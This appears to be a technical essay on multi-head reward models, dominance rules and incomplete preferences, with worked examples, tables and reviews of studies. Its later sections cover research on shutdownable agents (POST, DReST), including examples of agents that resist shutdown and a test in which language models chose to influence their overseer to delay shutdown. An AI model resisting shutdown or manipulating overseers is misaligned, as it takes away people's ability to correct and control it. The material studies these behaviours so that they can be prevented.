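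|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 | 50% |
| A quarter | (0.875, 0.125) | 0.14 | 59.0% |
| Half | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.33 | 70.5% |
| Three quarters | (0.625, 0.375) | 0.60 | 84.4% |
| All the way | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 100% |

All the errors are false preferences, as with any inner approximation. At the halfway point, they make up 29% of the network's rankings. With three heads, the same halfway move raises the share of pairs that the network ranks from 25% to 50%, so half of its rankings are false.

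These figures are geometry, and they leave open whether training really moves heads in this way. One reason to expect it is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training includes. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, studied networks that learn several numerical targets by minimising squared error. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the weights of the heads, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the targets. With weight decay, they found that $WW^\top$ becomes proportional to

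$$\Sigma^{1/2}-\gamma^{1/2}I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. They explain this with a simplified model that lets the features of each training example take any value, as if the layers below the heads could produce anything.

In the simplified model, training also shrinks the fitted scores. It reduces their standard deviation by $\sqrt\gamma$ along every principal direction of the targets, and removes any direction whose standard deviation is smaller than that. Suppose comfort and fulfilment each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their common part then has a standard deviation of 1.34, and their difference has one of 0.45. If $\sqrt\gamma$ is 0.27, training keeps 80% of the common part but only 40% of the difference. The two heads then put weights of (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) on comfort and fulfilment, and they rank options exactly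 as the heads halfway to the mean do. If $\sqrt\gamma$ reaches 0.45, training removes the difference and the two heads become identical.

The effect of weight decay depends on the correlation between the targets. If two targets are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their outputs shrink evenly and their rankings don't change. When the targets are negatively correlated, their difference varies more than their sum, so weight decay shrinks the sum proportionally more. The heads' rankings then conflict more often, which causes false incomparabilities.

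Andriopoulos and colleagues confirmed the predicted weights on six datasets of robot control, driving and age estimation. The pattern appeared only when they added a little weight decay. However, none of their pairs of targets had a correlation above 0.06, so the experiments don't test correlated targets, the case that matters most here. Rangamani and Unal (2026) come closer to testing it in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*. They found the same simplification below the last layer, and included a dataset with four measurements of how long a graphics processor takes for one task. They expected these four targets to amount to a single dimension, and they report that networks showing the collapse learn the true dimension of such redundant targets.

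They take this as a sign that the networks generalise rather than memorise. Ignoring small differences between four near-copies is sensible when predicting running times, but under a dominance rule those differences determine which options are incomparable. If two heads agree on 95% of pairs, the only reason to have both may be the 5% on which they disagree.

Some of the pull is already in the ratings. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) had a model rate transcripts of customer-support contacts on several aspects. The ratings of the agent and the outcome closely followed the overall verdict, while those of the product and the customer's effort followed it less closely. A contact that goes well may really go well in most respects, but a single model rating one transcript also tends to make its answers consistent, and the study couldn't fully separate the two causes. The study examined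 service ratings rather than the heads of a reward model, but the same doubt applies when one person or model supplies the ratings for every head.

### When every head has to be right

Random errors have the opposite effect. Suppose one option is better on every intended measure, and each head ranks the pair correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, five heads are all correct with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, and ten heads are all correct only 35% of the time. To preserve 90% of such rankings, ten heads would each have to be correct about 99% of the time.

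Noise can also create false preferences, mainly when there are few heads. When exactly one head should disagree with the rest, the network still ranks the pair 18% of the time with two heads, 6.6% with five and 3.9% with ten. A designer can't rely on noise to cancel the effect of heads moving together, because the two problems affect different pairs.

If the heads tend to make the same mistakes, more rankings survive, but more of them are reversed. The middle column assumes normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.5 between any two heads.

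| Result for a pair that all heads should rank | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads: correct ranking | 59% | 71% | 90% |
| Ten heads: correct ranking | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Five heads: reversed ranking | 0.001% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Ten heads: reversed ranking | almost never | 0.2% | 10% |

This differs from an ordinary ensemble, in which several models estimate the same quantity and the designer averages them. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives the accuracy of $m$ equally good models with correlation $\eta$ between their errors:

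$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma_0^2\,\big(1+\eta(m-1)\big)}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the size of each model's errors and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If each model alone is right 90% of the time, ten independent models together exceed 99.99%. With a correlation of 0.5 they reach 95.8%, and no number of further models gets them past 96.5%. Extra members of an ensemble average errors out, whereas each extra head under a dominance rule is another chance for an error to block a ranking.

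A designer could combine the two by training ten copies of each head, averaging the copies, and applying dominance to the averages. If errors had a correlation of 0.5 among copies and were independent between different heads, the share of five-head rankings that survive would rise from 59% to 81%. These percentages are also calculated, and averaging helps only if the copies don't all share the same errors.

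*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shared error. One adds the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't change how they compare. The other depends on the response, and averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose every head overrates long answers. A long answer that leads a short one by 1 on the first head and trails by 0.5 on the second should be incomparable with it. If the error raises the long answer's score by 0.6 relative to the short one's on both heads, the long answer leads by 1.6 and 0.1, and the network wrongly prefers it.

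The heads are also unlikely to be equally accurate. *Poolwise* (2026) reports how reliably a single annotator's ratings agree with the others' in HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated on several attributes. Reliability was 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, but only 0.26 for coherence. A designer using a weighted sum can give a noisy attribute little weight, but under componentwise dominance a noisy head can block a ranking as easily as any other. If errors are independent, four heads that are right 95% of the time and one that is right 65% of the time preserve only 53% of the rankings.

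### What the heads share

The heads can use only the directions contained in the shared description $h(a)$ of an option. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) derives, in the same simplified model, why weight decay confines the features to as many dimensions as there are targets, even in a much wider layer. Those dimensions are enough for the heads present during training, but they can limit a head added later. Suppose the designer freezes the shared layers and adds a head for job security. If the features have collapsed to two dimensions, one for comfort and one for fulfilment, the new head can only be a weighted sum of those two. The limit depends on the span of the heads rather than their number, so the sixteen heads in the earlier round-cone example need only three dimensions.

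Freezing the shared layers also makes it easier for heads with the same labels to converge on the same scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) built a ten-head reward model from Gemma-2B, a small language model. The study first trained the full network with one head, then added nine more, froze everything else and trained each head independently. Each head is a linear function with 2,048 weights, so its Bradley–Terry loss is convex, and a small penalty on the weights gives it a single minimum. If all ten heads use the same labels and penalty and are fully trained, they therefore reach the same scores wherever they start. Any remaining disagreement comes from unfinished training and is not evidence about which responses are incomparable.

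*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes the same risk for image classifiers, where separately initialised heads on frozen layers can become highly correlated. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) describes how gradient descent pushes parallel parts of a network towards similar representations unless something enforces diversity. Neither paper covers reward heads.

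If the shared layers keep learning, the heads can interfere with each other there. Suppose the first head's loss falls fastest when two shared weights move in the direction (1, 0), and the second's when they move in the direction (−3, 1). Adding these gives (−2, 1), which lowers the second loss but raises the first. Multiplying all of one head's target scores by ten can make its gradient large enough to cause this, even though the intended dominance relation stays the same.

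Heads can disagree about options without this interference. A head and its exact opposite disagree on every pair, yet both can read the same feature with opposite signs, and matching errors then produce the same gradient on the shared layers. If the shared layers can fit every head at once, all the gradients vanish at that solution, so interference may only slow training. It does lasting damage when the layers are too small or training stops early, leaving the head with the weaker gradient less accurate.

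The clearest measurement of conflicting gradients comes from *ACE-SQL* (2026), which trained one network both to choose relevant database columns and to write database queries. The share of gradient pairs pointing in opposing directions stayed high throughout training, and simply adding the gradients could weaken both abilities. More encouragingly, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gave a language model five specialised output heads on shared layers and improved on the original model for all five objectives, which it attributes partly to reduced interference. In both studies the outputs produce text or actions, so a reward model's heads may behave differently.

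Sharing layers can also improve the heads. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry head and several attribute heads on the same layers, using a 7-billion-parameter model, 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated responses. Joint training raised the attribute heads' combined score from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench, another such test. One of their theorems also links the two kinds of head. If the attribute scores are on the whole positively correlated with the overall preference, a high Bradley–Terry score guarantees a minimum for the average attribute score.

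This evidence is incomplete for a dominance rule. Both benchmarks test which response a model scores higher, and the network's score is the average of its attribute heads. If all the attribute heads had become copies of the Bradley–Terry head, their average would do as well as that head, and we couldn't tell from the benchmark scores that the network no longer had any incomparable pairs. The theorem limits only the average, so it doesn't show that the heads have become copies either.

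With choice data, a head can also remain unused. When someone accepts both options in a pair, the Pareto-embedding loss affects, for each option, only the head on which that option has its largest lead over the other. The lead on an average of two heads never exceeds the larger of the leads on those heads, so a third head that starts as the average of the other two gets no direct signal from accepted pairs, apart from ties. Rejected options still affect it, but only by rewarding a larger lead for the chosen option. If the intended cone has three extreme rays, one may stay uncovered. This follows from the loss formula, but changes in the shared layers might move the third head away from the average. No experiment seems to have tested how often they do.

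### Keeping the heads apart

A common remedy for interference is gradient projection, or PCGrad, which removes the part of each head's direction that opposes another head's. In the example with two shared weights, (1, 0) becomes (0.1, 0.3) and (−3, 1) becomes (0, 1). Their sum, (0.1, 1.3), lowers both losses. *ACE-SQL* used this method to stabilise training. However, *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that PCGrad has guarantees only for two objectives. With more, the combined step can still raise one of the losses.

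The alternative in that paper, UPGrad, projects each gradient directly onto the set of steps that oppose none of the gradients. This set is a cone, built the same way as the cone of differences that count as weak improvements, but with gradients in place of utility functions. However, projection only prevents one head from interfering with another's training. If two heads have the same labels, their gradients don't conflict, so projection doesn't stop the heads from merging.

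Decorrelation penalties address merging, but they require the designer to know how different the heads should be. Suppose the intended heads are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and a penalty forces them to be perpendicular, as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network then ranks 50% of directions instead of 70.5%, losing 29% of the intended rankings.

High correlation between heads is therefore weak evidence of a fault. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) extracts reward heads from the main perpendicular directions in preference data, then measures how much weight each head gets for each kind of task. The weights for storytelling and for humour had a correlation of about 0.87. Two heads at an angle with that cosine would leave only 16% of directions unranked, but the weights may be correlated because good stories and good jokes share similar qualities.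 Perpendicular heads also needn't lie on the extreme rays of the intended cone, and principal component analysis alone doesn't determine which end of each direction is better.

Whitening, which transforms scores so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable, can do more harm. With two heads of equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, a standard version replaces each head with twice itself minus the other, up to scale. An option that leads another by 3 on comfort and 1 on fulfilment then scores 5 higher on the first new head but 1 lower on the second, so the Pareto rule no longer ranks the two options. If the intended heads are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the share of directions of difference between options that the rule ranks falls from 50% to 20.5%.

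*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a related reversal in training a language model on school mathematics. One reward was for correct answers and the other for answers that were both correct and in the required format. When the correlation between the rewards was above a threshold, the method gave the most credit to answers that were correct but ignored the format, and the format reward fell during training. The correlation was about 0.41 at step 50 and 0.19 at step 500. The study did not test whether reward models that learn from overlapping data become as correlated as its mathematics rewards.

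Whitening is safer if the designer applies it to the targets and undoes it afterwards. In the simplified model of weight decay, whitened targets shrink equally in every direction, so undoing the whitening gives the intended scores multiplied by a constant, and the rankings stay the same. This prediction would need testing in real networks, where undoing the whitening also mixes the heads' errors.

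*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) deals with redundancy when it combines reward models. It multiplies the weight of model $k$ by

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne k}|C_{kj}|},$$

where $C_{kj}$ is the correlation between the outputs of models $k$ and $j$. Two perfect copies each get half the weight of an independent model. That is reasonable for a weighted sum, but it has no effect under a dominance rule. The absolute value also treats a head and its exact opposite as copies, although the two together remove all strict preferences.

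Other remedies encourage the heads to disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* trains its heads to agree on normal images and differ on unfamiliar ones. *POETS* (2026) trains several versions of a language model on shared layers, each with a small set of added weights that have their own learning rate. In its best runs, a measure of the versions' differences came close to its maximum after 5% of training, then slowly fell as the versions converged on one solution. Both methods use disagreement to represent uncertainty. But a designer of incomplete preferences wants lasting disagreement on particular pairs of options, and a general push for diversity doesn't identify those pairs.

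Giving each head more layers of its own is a more direct solution. *IntelliAsk* (2026) keeps a language model frozen and adds a small transformer for each objective, and found that this worked better than simpler heads. The small transformers can't interfere with each other, but they still depend on the frozen model's features. Fully separate networks remove that dependence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reviews earlier studies, which found that ensembles were more robust when their members already differed before reward training began. But separate networks take roughly $K$ times as much compute to train and run, and they lose the gains that Zhang, Liu and colleagues got from sharing. They can still learn the same errors from the same annotators, and if the labels force a choice on every pair, their outputs can merge just as those of one network's heads do.

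## What happens to incomparability when a policy is trained on the scores?

Training a policy can remove incomparability from an agent's preferences even if its utility heads are accurate. An agent that can list its options can score each one and apply the dominance rule directly. But a robot that makes thousands of small movements has too many options to list, so designers usually train a policy, a second network that picks each action. Let $J_k(\theta)$ be the expected score on head $k$ of a policy with weights $\theta$. Each training step has to turn $K$ such scores into a single change to $\theta$, so it needs some way to trade one head off against another, even when the dominance rule ranks neither option above the other.

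### One step for several heads

The gradient $g_k$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J_k$ fastest. A small step in direction $d$ changes $J_k$ in proportion to $d\cdot g_k$, so $J_k$ falls if that number is negative. Suppose the policy has two weights, and the gradients are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.5,1)$. Their sum is $(0.5,1)$, and a small step in that direction raises $J_1$ and $J_2$ in proportion to 0.5 and 0.75.

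Multiplying the second head's scores by ten doesn't affect dominance, but it changes the second gradient to $(-5,10)$ and the sum to $(-4,10)$, so a step along the sum now lowers the first head. In this example, such a step raises both heads only if the multiplier is between 0.4 and 2. Adding the gradients is equivalent to training on the sum of the heads, which is a single utility function. The scale of each head sets its weight in that sum, even if the designer never considered the scale.

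Multiple-gradient descent instead looks for a direction that raises every head. It considers all weighted averages of the gradients and takes the shortest:

$$d=w\,g_1+(1-w)\,g_2=(1.5w-0.5,\ 1-w).$$

The length is smallest at $w=7/13$ (about 0.54), which gives $d\approx(0.31,0.46)$. Both heads then gain about 0.31. The gains are equal because the shortest average, when it uses both gradients, is perpendicular to the line joining them.

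If the second head is again ten times larger, the weight on the first rises to about 0.96 and the direction becomes $(0.74,0.44)$. Both heads still gain, but in the original units the first gains 0.74 and the second only 0.07. So the method improves both heads at any scale, but the scale affects how much each one gains. A designer can remove this dependence by first rescaling every gradient to length 1. That is also a choice about how to divide the gains, and the dominance relation gives no reason to prefer it to any other.

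The method also fails when one head is dead, meaning that it scores every outcome the same. Such a head is harmless under Pareto dominance, but its gradient is zero everywhere, so the shortest weighted average of the heads' gradients is also zero and training never starts.

### Where training stops

A policy is Pareto-stationary when, to a first approximation, no small change to its parameters raises every head's score. If the parameters are unconstrained, this happens exactly when some weighted average of the scores' gradients is zero. For example, the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ cancel with weights of two thirds and one third.

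There are usually many undominated policies. Suppose an agent can pick $a$, which scores $(1,0)$, $b$, which scores $(0,1)$, or a worthless option, which scores $(0,0)$, and training directly adjusts the probability of each option. The policy's expected scores are then the probabilities of $a$ and $b$, so every policy that never picks the worthless option is undominated. The table shows which of these policies training reaches.

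| Starting probabilities of $a$ and $b$ | Scale of second head | Step rule | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5 | original | shortest average | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | original | shortest average | 0.70, 0.30 |
| 0.1, 0.5 | ten times larger | shortest average | 0.46, 0.54 |
| 0.1, 0.5 | ten times larger | sum of gradients | 0, 1 |

The heads don't rank any of these four results above the others. Which one training reaches depends on the starting point, the step rule and the scale. In a real network, training can also stop at a dominated policy if no small change raises both heads' scores, even though a very different policy would.

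### A completion or only a selection?

The weights that make the gradients cancel act as an exchange rate between the heads. A policy that uses the same rate everywhere has in effect completed its preferences, even though the heads still leave $a$ and $b$ unranked. In that case, training has done more than select one acceptable policy out of many.

The better description depends on how many decisions the policy covers. If the designer trains a separate policy for each decision and $a$ improves to $(1.01,0)$, the shortest-average rule still ends at probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.70 from the first starting point. So unlike an agent that maximises the sum of the scores, separately trained policies can show the insensitivity to small improvements that is typical of incomparability.

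A single policy trained on many decisions is different, because training averages each head's score over all of them. Suppose that half the time the agent chooses between law at (8, 3) and music at (4, 7), and half the time between a better-paid legal job at (8.1, 3) and music. An agent that has no preference in either case might toss a coin both times and average (6.025, 5). If it instead takes music in the first case and the better-paid legal job in the second, it averages (6.05, 5), which dominates the coin-tossing average. If it also takes music in the second case one time in two hundred, it scores higher on both heads than it would by tossing a coin.

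Training therefore doesn't stop at the two coin tosses, because as long as the policy randomises in both cases, training can increase both heads' averages by making the policy respond to the raise. More generally, if a network can adjust its behaviour in each decision independently, the weights on the heads that cancel the gradients of the averages must also cancel the gradients in every decision, so the same weights apply throughout. This is the training counterpart of Evren's theorem, under which an agent that plans everything from the start acts as if it had fixed the weights.

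A flexible network that has finished training on many decisions therefore tends to behave like an agent with complete preferences, even though nobody chose the weights and another random start might produce different ones. Stopping early or using a less flexible network may prevent this, but neither lets the designer ensure that the intended gaps remain. To keep those gaps in the agent's behaviour, a designer can have the agent use the heads whenever it acts, or reward it for something other than high scores.

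### Choices that unfold over time

Using the heads to choose an action is harder when the action's results depend on what the agent does next. Suppose one action ends the task with scores of (3, 3), and another leads to a later choice between (5, 4) and (2, 6). The second action dominates the first if the agent will go on to choose (5, 4), but the two are incomparable if it will choose (2, 6). So dominance between single actions is undefined until the later choices are fixed.

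An agent with one utility head can value an action by assuming that it will later choose whatever scores highest. With two heads, there may be no best continuation. Suppose an action can lead to either (5, 4) or (2, 6), depending on what the agent chooses later. Taking the highest later score on each head separately would give the action (5, 6), which no policy can achieve. The agent would then rank this action above an alternative at (4, 5), although neither continuation dominates that alternative.

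Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once, therefore attaches a vector of values to a whole policy, starting from a given state. To choose between policies, it usually applies a utility function to these vectors. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that the best policy can change partway through a task even when nothing unexpected happens. In their example, an agent first collects (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). Its utility function is

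$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{x^2+1}+\frac{y}{20}.$$

| | Choose (2, 20) | Choose (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total from the start | (3, 20), utility 4.16 | (4, 1), utility 4.17 |
| Total after the first step | (2, 20), utility 3.24 | (3, 1), utility 3.21 |

At the start the agent plans to take (3, 1), but one step later it prefers (2, 20). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that any continuous utility function has a best policy for each state considered separately. They also prove that a stronger condition is enough for one policy to be best in every state, namely that the utility function is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum. Fixed weights meet this condition, so the standard way to get a consistent plan also completes the preferences.

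The reversal comes from the rule for choosing between the two plans. Dominance alone doesn't cause it, because adding (1, 0) to both vectors leaves their comparison unchanged, so the plans are incomparable at both points.

Set-valued methods, such as Van Moffaert and Nowé's (2014), postpone the choice by storing several vectors for each action. Working back from the end of the task, they add the immediate reward to every vector available from the next state, combine the results for all actions and discard the dominated ones. In the example, the set after the first step is {(2, 20), (3, 1)}, so the set at the start is {(3, 20), (4, 1)}. If the agent then selects (4, 1), it subtracts the (1, 0) it has collected and aims for the remaining (3, 1), remembering this target so that it doesn't change plans midway.

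The sets can become very large. Suppose an agent makes a series of choices and can add 1 to either head at the first, 2 at the second, 4 at the third, and so on. After ten choices there are 1,024 undominated totals, and after twenty there are more than a million. Many methods keep only the policies that are best under some weighted sum, so they can miss other undominated policies. The stored set preserves the incomparabilities, but the agent still has to select one vector before it can act.

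Converting trajectory scores into step rewards can add further error. Most reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step, but a head may score only complete trajectories. Suppose a head gives a two-step trajectory a score of 1 if the agent repeats its action and 0 if it switches. No rewards for the separate steps can add up to these scores unless the second state records which action came first. Drago and colleagues fit step rewards to trajectory scores by least squares and bound the resulting loss. If the squared errors add up to at most $\eta$ across all trajectories and $m$ heads, then for every policy that is undominated under the original scores, some policy that is undominated under the fitted ones has a total shortfall of at most $2\sqrt{m\eta}$. For two heads scaled from 0 to 1 and $\eta=0.01$, this is 0.28. Although the bound limits the agent's loss on the heads, a small error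 can still turn an incomparable pair into a ranked one.

### A reward for varied choices

Another approach trains the agent's behaviour directly, without vector outputs. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes this to keep artificial agents from resisting shutdown. The length of a trajectory is the time before the agent is shut down. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

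Here "preference" refers only to behaviour. The agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it would always choose $X$ over $Y$, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

These gaps are more extreme than most that a set of utility functions produces. In the career example, the agent would prefer music to law if music improved from (4, 7) to (9, 7). Under POST, no improvement, however large, creates a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Two heads can still represent such an order over trajectories that occur with certainty. One head ranks longer trajectories higher, the other ranks shorter ones higher, and both rank trajectories of equal length by quality.

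Ordinary training wouldn't produce random choice, because an agent that can observe the full state of its environment always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, get around this by having the agent repeat the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices. Their reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. On run $i$, a coin of value $c$ gives a reward of

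$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\ \frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect at that length.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one three times and the short one once. On the fifth run, collecting everything available earns 0.9 on a long trajectory and 1.11 on a short one. An agent with a memory could always choose the length it had used less, but an agent without one can do no better than randomise. Over 32 runs, always choosing the same length earns about 15.9, a 70–30 split about 30.6 and an even split about 32.7. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises expected reward randomises evenly between lengths and collects as much as possible at each length.

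### What the agents learned

Thornley and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. They used two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

$$-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l).$$

With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.5 for an 89–11 split and 0 when the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the expected share of coins that the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose. An agent that always takes the short trajectory and gets the only coin within reach therefore has a usefulness of 1, even if far more coins are available on the long trajectory.

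Thornley and colleagues trained the first agents in a single gridworld at a time. These agents stored a separate set of choice probabilities for every situation instead of using a network. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the task and tested it on 1,000 prompts with larger coin values. The default agents in the table got a reward equal to the value of each coin.

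| Agent | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one gridworld | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Language model, new prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The network agents trained with DReST were more useful on new gridworlds than the default agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduces overfitting. Performance also depended on the variety of the training tasks. With only 34 gridworlds and a shorter training run, PPO's test neutrality was 0.52 and its usefulness 0.51. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies raised these to 0.81 and 0.74. The language model took longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with the default reward.

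So training can produce random choice between lengths that carries over to new tasks, while choice within each length stays close to deterministic in the language model. It is less clear whether this amounts to incomplete preferences, because indifference could also explain the random choice unless it continues after one option is slightly improved.

Thornley and colleagues tried a similar test with larger changes, dropping the division by $m$ and varying the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality was above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so even a tenfold difference didn't produce a firm choice. But they trained different agents for each value. Their argument that DReST leads to incomplete preferences also combines the choices of agents from separate gridworlds, and they acknowledge that they hadn't yet trained a single agent to show the whole pattern.

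The language model comes closer, because one model faced many different coin values. Its average neutrality was 0.97, so neutrality was below 0.5 on at most about 7% of prompts. It also always took the larger coin after pressing the button. Improving the longer trajectory therefore hardly affected the model's choice between it and the shorter one, but did affect its choice between two long trajectories. No single utility function for trajectories fits both results.

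However, the model may have learned a simpler rule. Dividing by $m$ makes the best short trajectory and the best long one equally rewarding in every task, so the model may just find the best option at each length and choose between them at random. This would satisfy the behavioural definition of a gap without the model having conflicting standards. The model's written explanations don't help to show what it learned, since it sometimes describes pressing the button as the best choice and sometimes not pressing it.

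DReST also requires the trainer to know in advance where the gaps should be and to recognise them during training. This is easy for trajectory lengths, which the trainer can count. Thornley notes that the same idea could apply to other contexts, if the agent should have preferences within each one but not between them. DReST is less suited to preferences like those in the career example, where the gaps depend on how two values conflict and disappear when one option becomes better on both.

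### From trajectories to lotteries

In real use, an agent can rarely be certain when it will be shut down. Thornley argues that competent agents will therefore always choose between lotteries that give some chance to every length under consideration. If so, random choice between lengths in training doesn't imply random choice between allowing and resisting shutdown.

To extend POST to such lotteries, Thornley assumes, among other things, that an agent with no preference between several results won't accept worse results just to shift probability between them. Under the resulting condition, Neutrality, the agent chooses one lottery over another if it is at least as good at every length and better at some length, regardless of how likely each length is. This is componentwise dominance with one score per length, where each score is an average over trajectories of that length only.

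The table gives two of Thornley's examples. In the first, an agent that values only paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip to make early shutdown less likely. In the second, an agent that earns money for its user can take a quick profit or invest.

| Option | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Overall expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
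| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Take quick profit | 1 | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 99% | 2.97 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would resist shutdown, but under Neutrality the agent allows it, because allowing it is better at both lengths. In the second case, neither option dominates. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its scores for the different lengths. With equal scales, investing has the higher total, 3 to 2.

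This addition is a scalarisation. As Thornley points out, it makes the agent's preferences complete over all the lotteries it is expected to face in use. The preference gaps between trajectories are meant to make the agent ignore the probability of shutdown, and they don't leave it lastingly undecided. A designer who wants an agent to stop and ask when values conflict therefore needs a different mechanism.

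A network that averages its heads' scores over all outcomes also cannot reproduce Neutrality, whatever heads it has, because Neutrality violates independence. In Thornley's example, lotteries $X$ and $Y$ both score 1 if shutdown comes early, but if it comes late, $X$ scores 6 and $Y$ scores 5. The agent therefore prefers $X$. Late shutdown has a probability of 20% under $X$ and 80% under $Y$. Now mix each of them half and half with a certain late shutdown that scores 1. The average score for late shutdown is then about 1.8 for the mixture containing $X$ and 2.8 for the one containing $Y$, so the agent prefers the mixture containing $Y$.

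Dominance at each length can also fail to prevent resistance. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent treats successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects 10 paperclips if it resists and is shut down late. Resisting then scores (0, 10), and allowing shutdown scores (1, 3). Neither option dominates, and resisting has the higher total. Thornley replies that succeeding with little effort would be stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would rarely succeed.

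Cullen and colleagues included one test with lotteries. In their sample prompt, a language model could leave its overseer alone and collect 21 coins if shut down early or 46 if shut down late. It could also influence the overseer, which made late shutdown much more likely but reduced the coins to 8 if shut down early or 30 if late. Influencing gave a slightly higher expected total (24.5 coins against 23.5) but fewer coins at either shutdown time, so a neutral agent would never do it. Over 100 prompts, the default model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time.

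The DReST model was much less likely to interfere, but 47% on 100 prompts is indistinguishable from a coin toss. The model may have learned to choose at random between the options, even when one is better at every length.

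## How can one check that a trained network has the intended preferences?

An agent that often chooses at random may lack a preference between the options, or it may have learned to choose at random whatever the options are. A tester who knows the intended utility functions and can read the network's scores can determine which by calculation. A tester who can only observe the agent's choices has to select the options carefully, and will still miss some faults.

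### Comparing the cones

By the uniqueness theorem, the network is exact when its heads and the intended functions have the same utility cone. To test this, a designer lists each head's score for every outcome and asks, for each intended function $v$, whether there are weights $a_k\ge0$ and a constant $c$ such that

$$v(x)=\sum_k a_k\,u_k(x)+c\quad\text{for every outcome }x.$$

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of outcomes. The designer then checks whether each head is the same kind of combination of the intended functions. As before, the network has false preferences if an intended function fails its check and false incomparabilities if a head fails.

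This calculation isn't NP-hard, because the weights don't have to be whole numbers. Aryal warns that some other calculations with finite sets of preferences may be NP-hard.

If the test fails, Farkas' lemma also guarantees an example of the fault, a pair of lotteries that the heads rank one way and $v$ ranks the other way. *Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (2025) states the lemma, which is the separation argument behind the uniqueness theorem for a finite list of functions.

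Suppose the intended functions score three outcomes, $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the heads score them as (0, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 3). Both heads pass, since the first head is three times the first intended function plus the second, and the second head is the first intended function plus three times the second. Now consider writing the intended function (0, 1, 0) as a weighted sum of the heads plus a constant. The constant must be zero because $x_0$ always scores 0. The weights must then satisfy $3a_1+a_2=1$ and $a_1+3a_2=0$, which gives $a_1=\tfrac38$ and $a_2=-\tfrac18$. The test fails because $a_2$ is negative.

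The lotteries $p=(0.3,0.2,0.5)$ and $q=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ show the consequence:

| Function | Score of $p$ | Score of $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Head (0, 3, 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Head (0, 1, 3) | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Intended (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Intended (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

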